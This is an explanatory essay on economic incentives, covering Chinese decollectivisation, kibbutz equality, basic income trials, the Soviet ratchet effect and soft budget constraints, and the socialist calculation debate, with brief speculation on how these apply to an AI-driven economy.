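For most of the commune period, peasants worked in production teams of about 20 to 30 neighbouring households. Members earned work points for each day in the fields, and the number depended on a grade they gave one another under the guidance of the team's leaders. At the end of the year, the team paid its taxes, then distributed some income according to basic needs and the rest according to points.

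On paper, this rewarded work. Lin (1989), in *The Household Responsibility System in China's Rural Reform*, explains why in practice it rewarded work very little. Consider a member who supplies a share *s* of the team's total effort. If the team could measure effort perfectly, a little more effort would raise both the harvest and that member's share of the points. The return would be:

*s* × marginal product + (1 − *s*) × average product

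The marginal product is what the extra effort adds to the harvest, and the average product is the harvest divided by all the effort that went into it. In a team of 25 equal workers, *s* is 0.04. If the marginal product is 1 yuan and the average product is 1.50, a member who adds 1 yuan to the harvest gains 0.04 + 1.44 = 1.48 yuan. Perfect measurement would give people a reason to work too hard. But if the team cannot measure effort at all, extra effort earns no extra points, and the member gains only a twenty-fifth of the additional harvest, or 0.04 yuan.

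Farm teams were close to the second case. Their members changed jobs through the season and worked over several acres. Nobody could judge the quality of the work until the harvest, and by then the weather had also affected the result. Close supervision would have cost more than it was worth.

In 1979 teams began to assign land to households by contract. The collective still owned the land. Each family owed a fixed delivery to the state and contributions to the team, and could keep or sell the rest. Lin gives figures for how quickly the system spread and how much labour farmers used.

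| | 1980 | 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that had switched to household farming | 14% | 98% |
| Days of labour per acre of wheat | 155 | 100 |
| Days of labour per acre of rice | 201 | 143 |
| Days of labour per acre of maize | 163 | 109 |

Farmers also ploughed 18 percent less land by tractor, yet agricultural output rose by 26 percent. Lin concludes that people put more effort into each day. Part of the fall in days worked may reflect days when people had turned up mainly for the work points, which is also a drawback of paying for attendance.

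The state also raised farm prices at the same time, and farmers used about twice as much chemical fertiliser in 1984 as in 1978. The best-known attempt to separate these causes, *The Impact of China's Economic Reforms on Agricultural Productivity Growth* (McMillan, Whalley and Zhu, 1989), attributed a little over three quarters of the productivity gain to the change in how peasants earned their income and the rest to higher prices. It measured productivity as output relative to all inputs combined, which already allows for the extra fertiliser.

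They set out their method in an earlier version, *Incentive Effects of Price Rises and Payment-System Changes on Chinese Agricultural Productivity* (McMillan, Whalley and Zhu, 1987), where the corresponding figure is 75 percent. It begins with an equation for a peasant's income:

income = share kept × price × output + fixed payment

In the commune, peasants received a fixed payment whatever they did, but they kept only part of any extra output. Under the household contract, each family kept all of its extra output but owed a delivery, so its fixed payment was negative.

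In this model, a higher price and a higher share kept by farmers have the same effect on effort, so the response to a price rise can be used to estimate the response to a change in the share. Farm prices rose by 22 percent relative to industrial prices in 1979, before the communes had changed much, and productivity rose by 4.1 percent. By 1984 prices were 43 percent above their 1978 level. At the same rate of response, that would have raised productivity by about 7.5 percent, but it rose by 37 percent. Incentives must account for a further 27.5 percent (1.075 × 1.275 is about 1.37), which means the share farmers kept must have more than tripled. If they kept 100 percent in 1984, they had kept about 30 percent in the communes.

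The result depends heavily on the figures for 1979. If peasants found extra effort less burdensome than those figures imply, incentives could account for as little as 40 percent of the gain. The method also attributes to incentives any gain that prices and inputs do not explain, such as gains from better seed or a better match of crops to land. McMillan and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate their estimate.

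The model also assumes that the burden of work does not depend on how rich a person is, so a fixed payment has no effect on effort. But the reform removed a guaranteed payment and imposed a fixed obligation at the same time as it let families keep more of their output. If peasants worked harder partly because they had lost the guarantee, the model would overstate the effect of the larger share. The estimate therefore cannot show that a guaranteed payment such as a basic income would leave effort unchanged.

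Provinces switched to household farming at different speeds, so Lin (1992), in *Rural Reforms and Agricultural Growth in China*, compared crop output across 28 of them from 1970 to 1987 to see whether it rose where more teams had switched. He concluded that household farming explained about half of the growth in output between 1978 and 1984. The other estimate, three quarters of the productivity gain, amounts to about 40 percent of the growth in output, so the two results are closer than they look.

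Sun and Chen review the objections in *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*. Xu pointed out in 2012 that Lin had matched each year's output with the number of teams that had switched by the end of that year, so some of the growth may have come before the switch. When Xu used the previous year's number instead, the effect was no longer statistically significant. Chris Bramall found that grain yields in Sichuan grew as fast in counties that switched late as in those that switched early. Both critics give more credit to what the collective era left behind, such as irrigation.

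To isolate the effect of the switch to household farming, Sun and Chen used the previous year's bad weather, because droughts and floods pushed provinces to make the switch. After accounting for irrigation and machinery, they found that a complete switch raised crop output by about 30 percent, compared with about 20 percent in Lin's work. But their method worked only after they stopped controlling separately for each year, so their estimate may include the effects of other nationwide changes. Together, the studies make a substantial effect likely, but its size remains uncertain. Growth slowed later in the 1980s, which Sun and Chen consider natural because peasants could move from low to high effort only once.

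Lin treats the reform as the peasants' own choice, because they began it without the central government's approval. Monthly Review, a socialist magazine, argues that officials pushed it through in places. In Zhejiang, less than 40 percent of teams had switched by June 1982, but more than 90 percent had by April 1983, after a series of meetings to correct "leftist errors". If officials did force the change, its speed is weaker evidence of what peasants wanted, but what happened to the crops is the same either way.

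### Equal sharing by choice

Chinese peasants could not leave their communes, so it is hard to separate the effects of sharing from the effects of compulsion. The Israeli kibbutz shared income much more equally and let members leave. Young socialist immigrants founded the first kibbutz in 1910. By 1995 there were 268, with about 120,000 members, and most had between 200 and 600 people. Members owned no private property, pooled everything they earned, and received equal shares. For a long time they lived better than the average Israeli.

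An economist would expect three problems: able members leave for better pay, less able people try to join, and everybody has a reason to shirk. Abramitzky (2007), in *The Limits of Equality*, studied the first most closely, using census records of people who left and data on each kibbutz's wealth, ideology and degree of equality. He found that better educated and more skilled members were the most likely to leave. More than a fifth of all members left between 1983 and 1995.

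The kibbutzim dealt with the second problem by restricting entry. Abramitzky has no comparable measurements of shirking, because his data cover who left and how equally each kibbutz shared income, not how hard people worked. He argues that social pressure kept people working, because members lived close together in small communities. Larger kibbutzim shared income as equally as smaller ones, so size did not undermine equality, at least within this range.

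Able members stayed in rich kibbutzim because anyone who left gave up all claim to the common property. Suppose half the members could earn 120 each and half could earn 80, whether they worked for the kibbutz or outside it, and the common property brought in an additional sum per member.

| Income from common property, per member | Equal share | What an able member can earn outside | What happens |
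|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 130 | 120 | Able members stay, and everyone gets 130 |
| 10 | 110 | 120 | Able members leave unless the kibbutz pays them 120, which leaves 100 for the others |

The richer kibbutz can afford full equality. The poorer one has to give up some equality or lose its best earners.

A financial crisis in the late 1980s made it possible to test this. A government programme against inflation unexpectedly left some kibbutzim much poorer than others, and new rules stopped them from borrowing from one another. The wealthier ones kept pay more equal. While all of them still shared equally, the wealthier ones also lost fewer members. By 2004 only about 15 percent of kibbutzim still shared everything equally, and most let members keep part of what they earned. Kibbutzim in the more socialist of the two main federations were almost 20 percentage points more likely to keep full equality.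 But wealth explained more of the differences than ideology did, and ideology had no important effect on who left.

This helps explain Lin's argument about China. In both accounts, members of a voluntary collective can share only so much, and shirk only so much, before the most productive members leave. A commune that people cannot leave no longer has to satisfy its best workers, but it then has no good way to make them work well.

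### Cash without conditions

Recent cash trials let people keep the full product of extra work, unlike Chinese teams and kibbutzim. In the largest American trial, the research organisation OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, whether or not they worked, and gave a comparison group of 2,000 people $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients worked 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week less than the comparison group, and that the share in the labour force was 2 percentage points lower. Excluding the payments, recipients' yearly income was about $1,500 lower. They had received $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so each extra dollar of cash reduced other income by about 13 cents. Recipients spent most of the freed time on leisure and did not move into better jobs.

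The German trial found no reduction in working hours. The charity Mein Grundeinkommen paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years from 2021, and researchers compared them with a larger group who were not paid. According to the results published in 2025, both groups averaged about 40 hours of work a week. The recipients were all between 21 and 40 and lived alone, and there were too few of them to rule out an effect as small as the American one.

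In Kenya, the charity GiveDirectly has been paying every adult in some villages about 75 US cents a day and has promised to continue for twelve years. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that, after about two years, people were working as much as before, but more worked for themselves and fewer for wages. This trial comes closest to a universal and lasting income, although the payment is far too small for anyone to stop working.

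Someone who knows the money will end after three years has a good reason to keep a job, so a permanent income might reduce work more than the American and German trials suggest. Also, outside donors paid for these trials, whereas a government would usually have to raise taxes to fund a permanent income.

### A floor and a ceiling

A floor guarantees a minimum income, while a ceiling limits what people can gain by doing more. The table below shows the difference for someone whose work produces 100 a week. In the fourth row, this person belongs to a team of 25 in which the other 24 all work.

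| Arrangement | Income without work | Income with work | Gain from working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage only | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Wage plus a payment of 40 | 40 | 140 | 100 |
| Payment of 40, wage taxed at 40% | 40 | 100 | 60 |
| Equal shares in a team of 25 | 96 | 100 | 4 |
| Household contract with 20 owed | −20 | 80 | 100 |

The cash trials tested the second arrangement, which leaves the gain from working at 100, so people cut back only because they need the money less. The Chinese reform moved peasants from something like the fourth arrangement towards the last, which changed both the income floor and the reward for work. A UBI funded by a tax on wages looks like the third arrangement. It weakens the reward for work, though far less than equal sharing does. We cannot tell from the cash trials how people would respond to that tax. A UBI funded from the profits of machines would match the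 second arrangement.

If machines did all the work, the last column would no longer matter for output, and this part of the lesson would no longer apply. It would still apply during a long transition in which, say, a tenth of people held jobs that machines could not do. Equal shares would discourage those people from working, while an income floor would still let them earn more by working.

The kibbutz evidence changes in a different way. Members left because they could earn more outside, and if nobody could earn much by working, that reason would disappear. Common property would then provide nearly everyone's income, which is the condition under which kibbutzim found equality easiest to keep. But private owners of machines might still move them, or the profits, to a country that shared less. A departing kibbutz member could not take the tractors. (Abramitzky does not discuss automation,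 so this extension of his argument is not his.)

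## Why did managers hide capacity and firms waste inputs?

Soviet managers hid capacity because planners raised targets after a good year, and firms wasted inputs because the state covered their losses. Neither habit came from laziness, and a manager could work hard to make a factory look less productive than it was.

### A higher target every year

Linz, in *Ratchet Effect*, puts a manager's bonus for fulfilling the output plan at 40 to 60 percent of monthly salary. Managers got somewhat more for exceeding the plan and no bonus if they missed it by even a little. Grigoriadis, in lecture notes on socialist economies, calls this the "Micawber effect", after the Dickens character who thought that spending sixpence less than one's income led to happiness and sixpence more to misery.

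Planners had to know what a factory could produce to set a sensible target, but its manager knew this much better than they did. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) build their model on this gap in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*. Soviet planners therefore set targets by adding an allowance for rising productivity to the factory's past output, a method known as "planning from the achieved level", but did not increase deliveries of materials to match. This produced the ratchet effect, in which good performance raises future targets and so gives managers a reason to hide capacity. Joseph Berliner described it in *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), for which he interviewed Soviet émigrés.

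Suppose a factory can make 120 units in a good year and 105 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. The first target is 100, and the first year is good. The manager earns a bonus of 10 for meeting the target, plus 0.5 for each extra unit. After each year, planners raise the target to the factory's best output so far. The table compares a manager who always produces as much as possible with one who beats the target by one unit each year.

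| Year | Target after full output | Expected bonus | Target when beaten by one | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 100 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 120 | 5 | 101 | 10.5 |
| 3 | 120 | 5 | 102 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 120 | 5 | 103 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 120 | 5 | 104 | 10.5 |
| **Total** | | **40** | | **52.5** |

After producing 120 units in the first year, the first manager can meet the new target only in good years, so the expected bonus is 5, half of the full 10. The cautious manager never has to produce more than 105 units in a year and collects a bonus every year. Over the five years the cautious manager delivers 515 units, while full output would average 570, so the country loses almost a tenth of what the factory could make.

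This result depends on the bad years. If capacity were 120 every year, full output would earn 20 in the first year and 10 in each later year, or 60 in all, and hiding capacity could not earn more. Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, also question the standard view that a ratchet makes managers produce less than they could. But Soviet factories had many bad years, because their output depended on deliveries that often came late or short.

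How long a manager expects to stay matters too. A cautious manager who knew of a transfer after the fifth year would produce as much as possible that year, since somebody else would inherit the target, raising the expected total to 56.25.

Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, calls the practice an almost universal feature of economic planning, and models the manager's choice as a trade-off between reward now and harder targets later. A simplified case gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose the bonus is 0.5 for every unit above the target, with no lump sum, and each new target moves half the way from the old target to the latest output. One extra unit this year earns 0.5. It also raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. The manager therefore loses 0.25 next year, 0.125 the year after, and in the end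 the whole 0.5. The only gain is getting the money sooner. If the manager discounts future money at a yearly rate *r*, and the target moves by a share *λ* of the gap, an extra unit is worth:

bonus rate × *r* ÷ (*r* + *λ*)

With *r* at 10 percent and *λ* at 50 percent, this comes to a sixth of the advertised bonus.

Managers who could produce more than the plan required gained more by using the surplus themselves than by reporting it. According to Linz, they saved materials for the next plan, traded them to other firms for cash or favours, or made extra goods and sold them unofficially. They were unlikely to be caught. They also ordered more inputs than they needed and kept asking for new investment. A new workshop raised the firm's target only after a state committee had certified it, and by then the manager usually had another project under way.

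### Rescuing a bad project

The bonus explains why a manager asked for more steel than the factory needed, but not why the cost of the steel was no obstacle. Most economists turn to János Kornai for that explanation. Kornai, a Hungarian, began as a convinced communist and economics editor of the party newspaper, but later lost his research post for publishing a critical study of how planning worked in Hungarian industry.

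Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" for a loss-making organisation's expectation that it will be rescued. Such organisations exist everywhere, but Kornai argued that they were far more common under socialism. In the memorial essay *János Kornai*, Maskin picks out two of the causes Kornai gave. First, a socialist government ran the country's enterprises and feared that people would blame it for the lost jobs if it closed one. Second, credit was centralised, so the body that had funded a failing project also decided whether to keep funding it.

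Maskin and Mathias Dewatripont analysed the second cause in a 1995 paper. Their argument holds even if the ministry is sensible and honest. Suppose a ministry has already spent 100 on a plant when it discovers that the project is bad. Finishing it will cost another 60, and the finished plant will yield 80.

| Decision | Total spent | Yield | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start and abandon | 100 | 0 | −100 |
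| Start and rescue | 160 | 80 | −80 |

Suppose a ministry has spent 100 on a plant that needs another 60 to finish and will then bring in 80. The 100 can't be recovered, so finishing the plant leaves the country 20 better off than abandoning it. Managers can predict in advance that the ministry will pay to finish. A finished plant brings its manager more staff and higher standing even if it never earns back its cost, so a manager with a bad project has reason to propose it and describe it as a good one. If the ministry could bind itself to refuse the extra 60, the manager would expect to end up with half a plant and would not propose the project, and the country would avoid a net loss of 80.

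A promise to refuse more money is easier to believe when credit comes from many lenders. Suppose the first bank cannot afford the extra 60 and the manager has to ask a second bank. The second bank knows the project less well, expects to get only 50 back, and refuses. Managers who foresee that refusal don't propose bad projects. But the second bank might also refuse a sound project that was slow to pay.

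### From rescues to shortages

A private firm that buys twice the steel it needs has to pay for it and may go bankrupt. A Soviet enterprise could pass the cost to the state, so higher prices did little to restrain it. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) quotes the economist Gérard Roland, who says that enterprises demanded more and more inputs as a result and barely reacted to prices. In his account, this led to general shortages, which changed how managers, consumers and planners behaved.

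Kornai called the outcome a shortage economy, in which buyers chronically cannot find goods at the set prices. He had researched these shortages and also experienced them when he tried to build a house in Budapest. He could hardly find the materials, and work stopped whenever a tradesman failed to turn up.

Over-ordering spreads because it penalises managers who don't do it. Suppose ten factories each need 10 tonnes of steel and exactly 100 tonnes are available. Nine managers ask for 12.5 tonnes to be safe, and one asks for the 10 he needs. Requests come to 122.5 tonnes, so the planners cut them all by the same proportion. The nine cautious managers get 10.2 tonnes each and the honest one gets 8.2. His factory misses its target while the others store their surplus, even though there was enough steel for everyone. Next year he will ask for more as well.

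Hoarding also makes the ratchet worse. When one factory stores steel, another runs short and has a bad year, and the risk of bad years makes a high target dangerous. So managers who cannot count on deliveries want a lower target and a larger stockpile. Many enterprises kept agents, known as *tolkachi* or "pushers", who travelled the country chasing supplies.

Maskin lists other ways soft budgets can cause shortages of consumer goods. The simplest is that wasteful enterprises produce fewer of them. Officials may also create a shortage on purpose, because it gives them the power to decide who gets what. In a 1994 model by Yingyi Qian, planners keep consumer prices low to stop bad enterprises from starting up. The low prices cause a shortage, so these enterprises can't get the consumer goods they would need as inputs.

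The British economist Richard Portes disputed that shortage was general. He found no evidence that households as a whole had more money than there were goods to buy. In his view, planners matched total incomes to total supply fairly well but set individual prices badly, so some goods ran out and others did not. Skidelsky, in *Winning a Gamble with Communism*, notes that the two sides never settled the dispute. He suggests that each was partly right at different times, since shortages became much more general in the late 1980s, when planners lost control of wages. Portes's objection also concerns households, while the soft budget constraint acts first on enterprises, so a country could roughly balance supply and demand in its shops while its factories still competed for scarce steel.

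### The reform of 1965

Soviet leaders knew about these habits, and Soviet newspapers discussed them openly. In September 1962 *Pravda* published an article by Evsei Liberman, an economist from Kharkov, who proposed judging enterprises by their profit in relation to their capital. He argued that what is profitable for society should be profitable for every enterprise. An enterprise judged this way would have a reason to use less steel. Under the old indicator, gross output, enterprises had no such reason and even gained by making products heavier and more expensive than necessary.

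The government first tried the idea in 1964 at two clothing factories, the Bolshevichka in Moscow and the Mayak in Gorky, which were to produce what shops ordered. The Mayak's manager soon received contradictory instructions from the regional economic council, which once threatened to punish him unless he cancelled his contracts with the shops. The results were still good enough for the government to extend the experiment to about 400 enterprises.

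Premier Alexei Kosygin introduced the general reform in September 1965. It made profitability and sales the main measures of success and cut the targets that superiors set for each enterprise from 30 to 9. Enterprises could keep part of their profit for bonuses, housing and new equipment. They also had to pay a charge on their capital, including idle machines and surplus stocks, so hoarding now cost them money. To encourage accurate plans, the rules penalised enterprises for ending up above or below their own figures.

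The first 43 enterprises switched to the new bonus rules at the start of 1966, and by the end of 1967 about 7,000 of the country's 45,000 industrial enterprises had done so. Many sold or gave away spare equipment. The economy grew faster in 1966–70 than in the previous five years. But the government had started with enterprises that were already profitable, which made the early results look better, and many things besides bonus rules affect growth over five years.

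The reform left too much of the old system in place. Ministries kept issuing orders that conflicted with the enterprises' own plans. The state still allocated the most important supplies, and deliveries remained unreliable, so a manager who gave up a stockpile to save on the capital charge might have to stop production later. Some enterprises handed over as much as 80 percent of their profits to the central budget. The reform also introduced no credible threat of closure, so enterprises still did not bear the consequences of their losses.

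Prices were another weakness of the reform. The state revised wholesale prices in 1967 but still set them, so a factory could look profitable just because officials had priced its product high. A deputy director of the Central Economic Mathematical Institute in Moscow warned in 1966 that profit would have no effect unless the government rebuilt the whole system of prices and incentives around it. Planners complained that wages were rising faster than productivity. After the Prague Spring of 1968, reform also looked politically dangerous, and between 1969 and 1971 the government revised or reversed many of the changes.

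### Managers who set their own targets

The next attempt targeted hidden capacity directly. Counterplans were originally workers' promises to exceed the state plan, and Soviet accounts traced the idea to a Leningrad factory in 1930. In 1971 the government built such promises into the bonus formula. *The new Soviet incentive model* (Weitzman, 1976) explains how the scheme worked.

Planners first gave an enterprise a provisional target and a provisional bonus. The enterprise could then choose a higher or lower target, and its planned bonus rose or fell with the choice. After the year ended, it received something extra for output above the target it had chosen, and lost something for any shortfall. Three rates governed the scheme:

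- *β*, the gain in planned bonus for each unit added to the target
- *α*, the reward for each unit produced above the chosen target
- *γ*, the penalty for each unit short of it

The scheme works if *α* is smaller than *β* and *β* is smaller than *γ*. Official instructions required *α* to be at least 30 percent below *β*, and *γ* at least 30 percent above it. For example, suppose a factory has a provisional target of 100 and a provisional bonus of 10, with *α* at 0.3, *β* at 0.5 and *γ* at 0.7. The manager knows that the factory can make 120.

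| Target chosen | Output | Planned bonus | Correction | Bonus paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 10 | +6 | 16 |
| 120 | 120 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 130 | 120 | 25 | −7 | 18 |

The manager does best by telling the truth. If the manager is unsure what the factory can make, the best target is the one that it has this chance of meeting:

(*γ* − *β*) ÷ (*γ* − *α*)

With the rates above, the manager's chance of meeting the target is 50 percent. If planners raise the penalty to 1.3, the manager chooses a safer target and the chance rises to 80 percent. Planners would want more caution from a steelworks than from a maker of ornaments, because a steel shortfall stops other factories. But Weitzman found no sign that Soviet planners had seriously worked out what the rates should be.

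Weitzman thought the scheme clever, but pointed out that it fully solved the problem only within a single period. The government meant to fix all the figures at the start of a five-year plan and keep them unchanged until it ended. This greatly weakened the ratchet but did not remove it, because another plan would follow.

In the last year of a plan, at the same rates, a manager whose factory can make 120 earns 20 by promising and delivering 120, but 12.5 by promising and delivering 105. Planners then use that year's output as the provisional target for the next plan and keep the provisional bonus at 10. The honest manager therefore starts the next plan with a provisional target 15 units higher, which reduces the bonus by 7.5 a year for five years. The total loss of 37.5 outweighs the 7.5 gained by honesty in the last year.

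The promise to leave the figures alone was also doubtful. The instructions allowed new targets in extraordinary situations but did not clearly define such situations, and the authorities had sometimes adjusted bonus schemes to reduce differences between enterprises. A manager who expects the government to take back a large bonus has little reason to earn one. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government again tried to weaken the ratchet by lengthening the planning period. Linz reports that this failed too, because bonuses still depended mainly on annual output targets and, without a wholesale market, enterprises still depended on their assigned suppliers.

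### Did the planners lack incentives or knowledge?

Austrian school economists, who follow Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek, think Kornai's explanation starts in the wrong place. In *János Kornai, the Austrians, and the political and economic analysis of socialism*, Boettke and Candela (2021) stress what people can and cannot know when they make decisions outside a market, and argue that the basic trouble was not that nobody had the right incentive to enforce budgets. Enterprises still competed under socialism, but for control of state resources instead of profit. Shortages made that control valuable, and soft budgets helped the people who had it turn it into money.

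Soviet coal mines ran at a loss by design, because the state set the price of coal below its cost and paid a subsidy on each tonne. A planner who saw a mine losing money could not tell from the accounts whether the mine was wasteful or the price was too low. Closing every loss-making mine would have shut some useful ones. Under such prices, a rule against rescuing any firm makes little sense, and budgets become soft because nobody can tell which losses are the firm's own fault.

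This is a good explanation of why profit did so little in the reform of 1965. But it cannot be the only cause of soft budgets, because governments in market economies also rescue large banks and companies. Those governments can use market prices, even if they misjudge particular firms. The ministry in the example of the half-built plant also knows exactly what it will get for its 60 when it decides to pay, but it could not make its earlier threat believable. Better prices would have helped Soviet planners identify bad projects, but a government may still rescue a project it knows is bad.

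Kornai later looked for a deeper cause in politics. In *The Socialist System* (1992), he treated the party's monopoly of power as the foundation on which the party had built the economy. On that view, a ruling party that wanted to keep control of enterprises would never leave them to succeed or fail on their own.

### Targets and rescues after automation

Replacing workers with machines removes neither the ratchet nor the soft budget constraint, because both concern the people who run an organisation and the people who oversee it. Somebody in an automated economy still has to decide how much a data centre should deliver, which projects to fund, and what to do when one fails. (Kornai and Weitzman wrote about enterprises run by people, so the applications to AI below are not theirs.)

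New machines can make the ratchet worse for a time. Bhaskar notes in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined* that the problem also arises in capitalist firms when they install new equipment. Nobody yet knows what the equipment can do, so the firm learns from the first results, and the operators have a reason to keep those results modest. An economy that replaced its machines every year or two would always face this problem. Sensors could reveal the capacity of a bottling line, but they would help much less with a research laboratory, where nobody knows in advance what results to expect from a good year.

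Competition is a better-tested remedy. Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, ran experiments in which employers could demand more from workers who had revealed high ability. Participants held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, and hardly at all when there was. A worker who can move to another employer has less to fear from showing ability. Soviet managers could change jobs, but the same planners controlled every factory they could move to.

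Credible promises also reduce the incentive to hide capacity. The American manufacturer Lincoln Electric built a reputation for not cutting its piece rates when workers earned a lot, so they could work fast without fear. In *The Ratchet Effect*, Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2022) tested for the effect in present-day firms using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. Firms raised targets after a good year, but managers who had done well found their next target easier to reach than before, so they had not been punished for their success. This was clearer in firms whose long-term commitments were more credible. Raising targets after success is therefore not enough on its own to make managers hide capacity. The Soviet state also raised targets after success, but it was the only employer, and managers had reason to doubt its promises.

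A state-owned AI sector could also lead managers to hide capacity and waste inputs. Suppose a ministry gives each public laboratory a yearly allowance of computing time. A laboratory that reports it can do its work with 60 percent of its allowance may get only that much the next year, so its director has a reason to hide the saving and use up the rest on unnecessary experiments. The ministry could avoid this by letting laboratories keep or sell what they save for a fixed number of years, if it resisted the temptation to take the savings back sooner.

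Automation has a more mixed effect on rescues. Fear of unemployment, one of the causes Kornai named, would matter much less if people no longer lived from wages. With an income guarantee, a government could close a failing plant without taking away anyone's livelihood, so firms should be less able to count on a rescue. But if the guarantee came from the profits of public companies, a failure would threaten everyone's income. Voters who received a dividend from five AI companies might demand a rescue as loudly as steelworkers once did. A fund with small stakes in thousands of companies would face less pressure, because one failure would barely reduce the payment.

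How new projects are funded matters as much as who owns old ones. A state that was the sole funder of a half-finished data centre would have sunk a very large sum into it, and would face the same choice as the ministry with the half-built plant. Private ownership does not guarantee that further funding will be refused, since a government may consider a private AI company too important to lose. Refusing would be easier if several independent investors had to approve each new round of funding and none could pass the cost to the treasury.

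General shortages would probably not return as long as prices could move. A rescued AI company that wanted too many chips and too much electricity would bid up the price of both, so other people would face higher electricity bills instead of queues.

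## Can a planner, or an AI, know what people want?

A computer can work out a consistent plan for thousands of goods in less than a second, provided someone gives it the right figures. Getting truthful figures is much harder. It is harder still to find out whether people would want something nobody has offered them, because they may not know themselves.

The socialist calculation debate over these questions began in 1920, and AI has revived it. In August 2026 the Financial Times columnist Martin Sandbu wrote that AI "could serve as the handmaid of the socialist planned economy". INDEP's *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026), a notice from a network that promotes democratic planning, presents him as arguing that AI makes a socialist economy possible, but in the passage it quotes he wrote only that AI might do this if it fulfils part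 of its promise.

### Mises, Lange and Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate by arguing that a socialist state could not allocate resources efficiently because it would have no genuine prices for capital goods, such as steel, machines and factory buildings. Those prices come from owners trading with each other, which cannot happen if the state owns all the capital goods.

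Suppose engineers can build a power station with either 10 units of steel and 2 of copper, or 6 of steel and 3 of copper. If copper is worth three times as much as steel, the second design is cheaper (15 against 16, counted in steel). If copper is worth five times as much, the first is cheaper (20 against 21). Planners can fit either design into a material balance kept in tonnes, but they can't tell from it which is cheaper for the country, because that depends on what other factories could have done with the metal.

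The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 that a planning board could find such prices by trial and error. In his version of market socialism, people would choose their own jobs and spend their wages and a social dividend as they liked. The board would set prices for capital goods, and managers would have to use those prices to choose the cheapest production method and expand output until another unit cost as much to make as it sold for. The board would raise a price when it saw a shortage and lower it when it saw a surplus.

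In the invented example below, the board starts with copper at 20 roubles and adds 1 rouble for every 10 units of shortage.

| Round | Price | Factories order | Mines supply | Shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 140 | 60 | 80 |
| 2 | 28 | 124 | 84 | 40 |
| 3 | 32 | 116 | 96 | 20 |
| 4 | 34 | 112 | 102 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 110 | 105 | 5 |

The price approaches 36, where factories order 108 units of copper and mines supply the same amount, and the board doesn't need to know what any factory does with its copper.

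Gosplan adjusted quantities instead of prices, so the Soviet record is not a fair test of Lange's scheme. But if the board revises prices once a quarter, the five rounds take a year, and demand may have changed by then. The scheme also works only if managers care about prices, and those with a soft budget constraint hardly did.

Friedrich Hayek made a different objection in 1945. As *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) summarises it, nobody can bring together in one place everything a planner would need to know. Much of it is "knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which lorry is about to make a journey half empty or who has spare stock when deliveries stop. Some of it is tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot easily write down or pass on.

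Hayek thought prices let people act on this knowledge without collecting it. Diplomatic Courier's *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work* retells his example of tin. When tin becomes scarcer, its price rises and its users economise without needing to know whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it.

### Calculating the plan

The earlier example of steel and coal comes down to one equation, *x* = 8 + 0.05*x*, where *x* is all the extra steel, 8 is what final users want and 0.05*x* goes into mining the coal. For a whole economy the equation has the same form:

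*x* = *Ax* + *d*

Here *d* lists how much of each good final users want, *A* is a table of how much of each good it takes to make every other, and *x* lists how much of each good the country has to produce.

In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, Fernández Salguero (2026) reports that a computer ran 90 rounds of such a calculation for 2,600 invented sectors in 0.008 seconds. Gosplan prepared roughly 2,600 balances for 1981, though the paper does not make this comparison. A real economy has far more products, and the links between them change, but computing power is no longer the main obstacle to a balanced plan.

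A balanced plan may still be a poor one, since many plans balance. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to choose the best of them for a given goal. His method also yields a number for each scarce input, which measures how much one extra unit would add towards the goal. In principle, this meets Mises's objection, because a planner could use these numbers as accounting prices to choose between the two power stations without a market in copper. But the planner must first know every available technique and how much people value each product, so Hayek's objection still applies.

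### Getting the figures

Soviet planners had to get many of their figures from managers who benefited from understating how much they could produce. A computer given the same reports would have produced a plan faster, but with the same errors.

Companies have since become much better at collecting information without asking anyone. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987 and could see each item's sales as they happened. By 1991 its system was generating orders for each store, and managers at headquarters decided what every store would stock.

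Walmart, which defenders of planning often cite as proof that it can work on a large scale, relies on sales data that record choices customers made at known prices, with money they could have spent elsewhere. Those choices contain information that a survey would miss. If an official asks 100 families whether they would like a larger flat, 90 may say yes. Perhaps 60 would still want it if they had to give up a tenth of everything else they buy, and 30 if they had to give up a fifth. A planner who abolished prices would lose the kind of data that makes Walmart's planning possible, and would have to ask every family about every such trade-off.

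Fernández Salguero points out that prices are incomplete too, because they do not automatically reflect pollution, people's rights or the needs of those without money. He cites the economists Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, who argue that the merits of Hayek's process depend on institutions and competition. Direct measurement works better than a price for air quality or the spread of a disease.

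### Finding out what nobody knows yet

Some information about what people want does not exist until somebody tries offering it to them. Soviet planners arranged mass production of cheap tinned seaweed under the 1981–85 five-year plan, according to *ИИ-коммунизм* ("AI communism"), a 2026 Russian article from Vesti.ru. Hardly anyone wanted it, and shops stacked the tins in pyramids. Private food companies also misjudge customers, but they lose money on unsold tins and stop making them.

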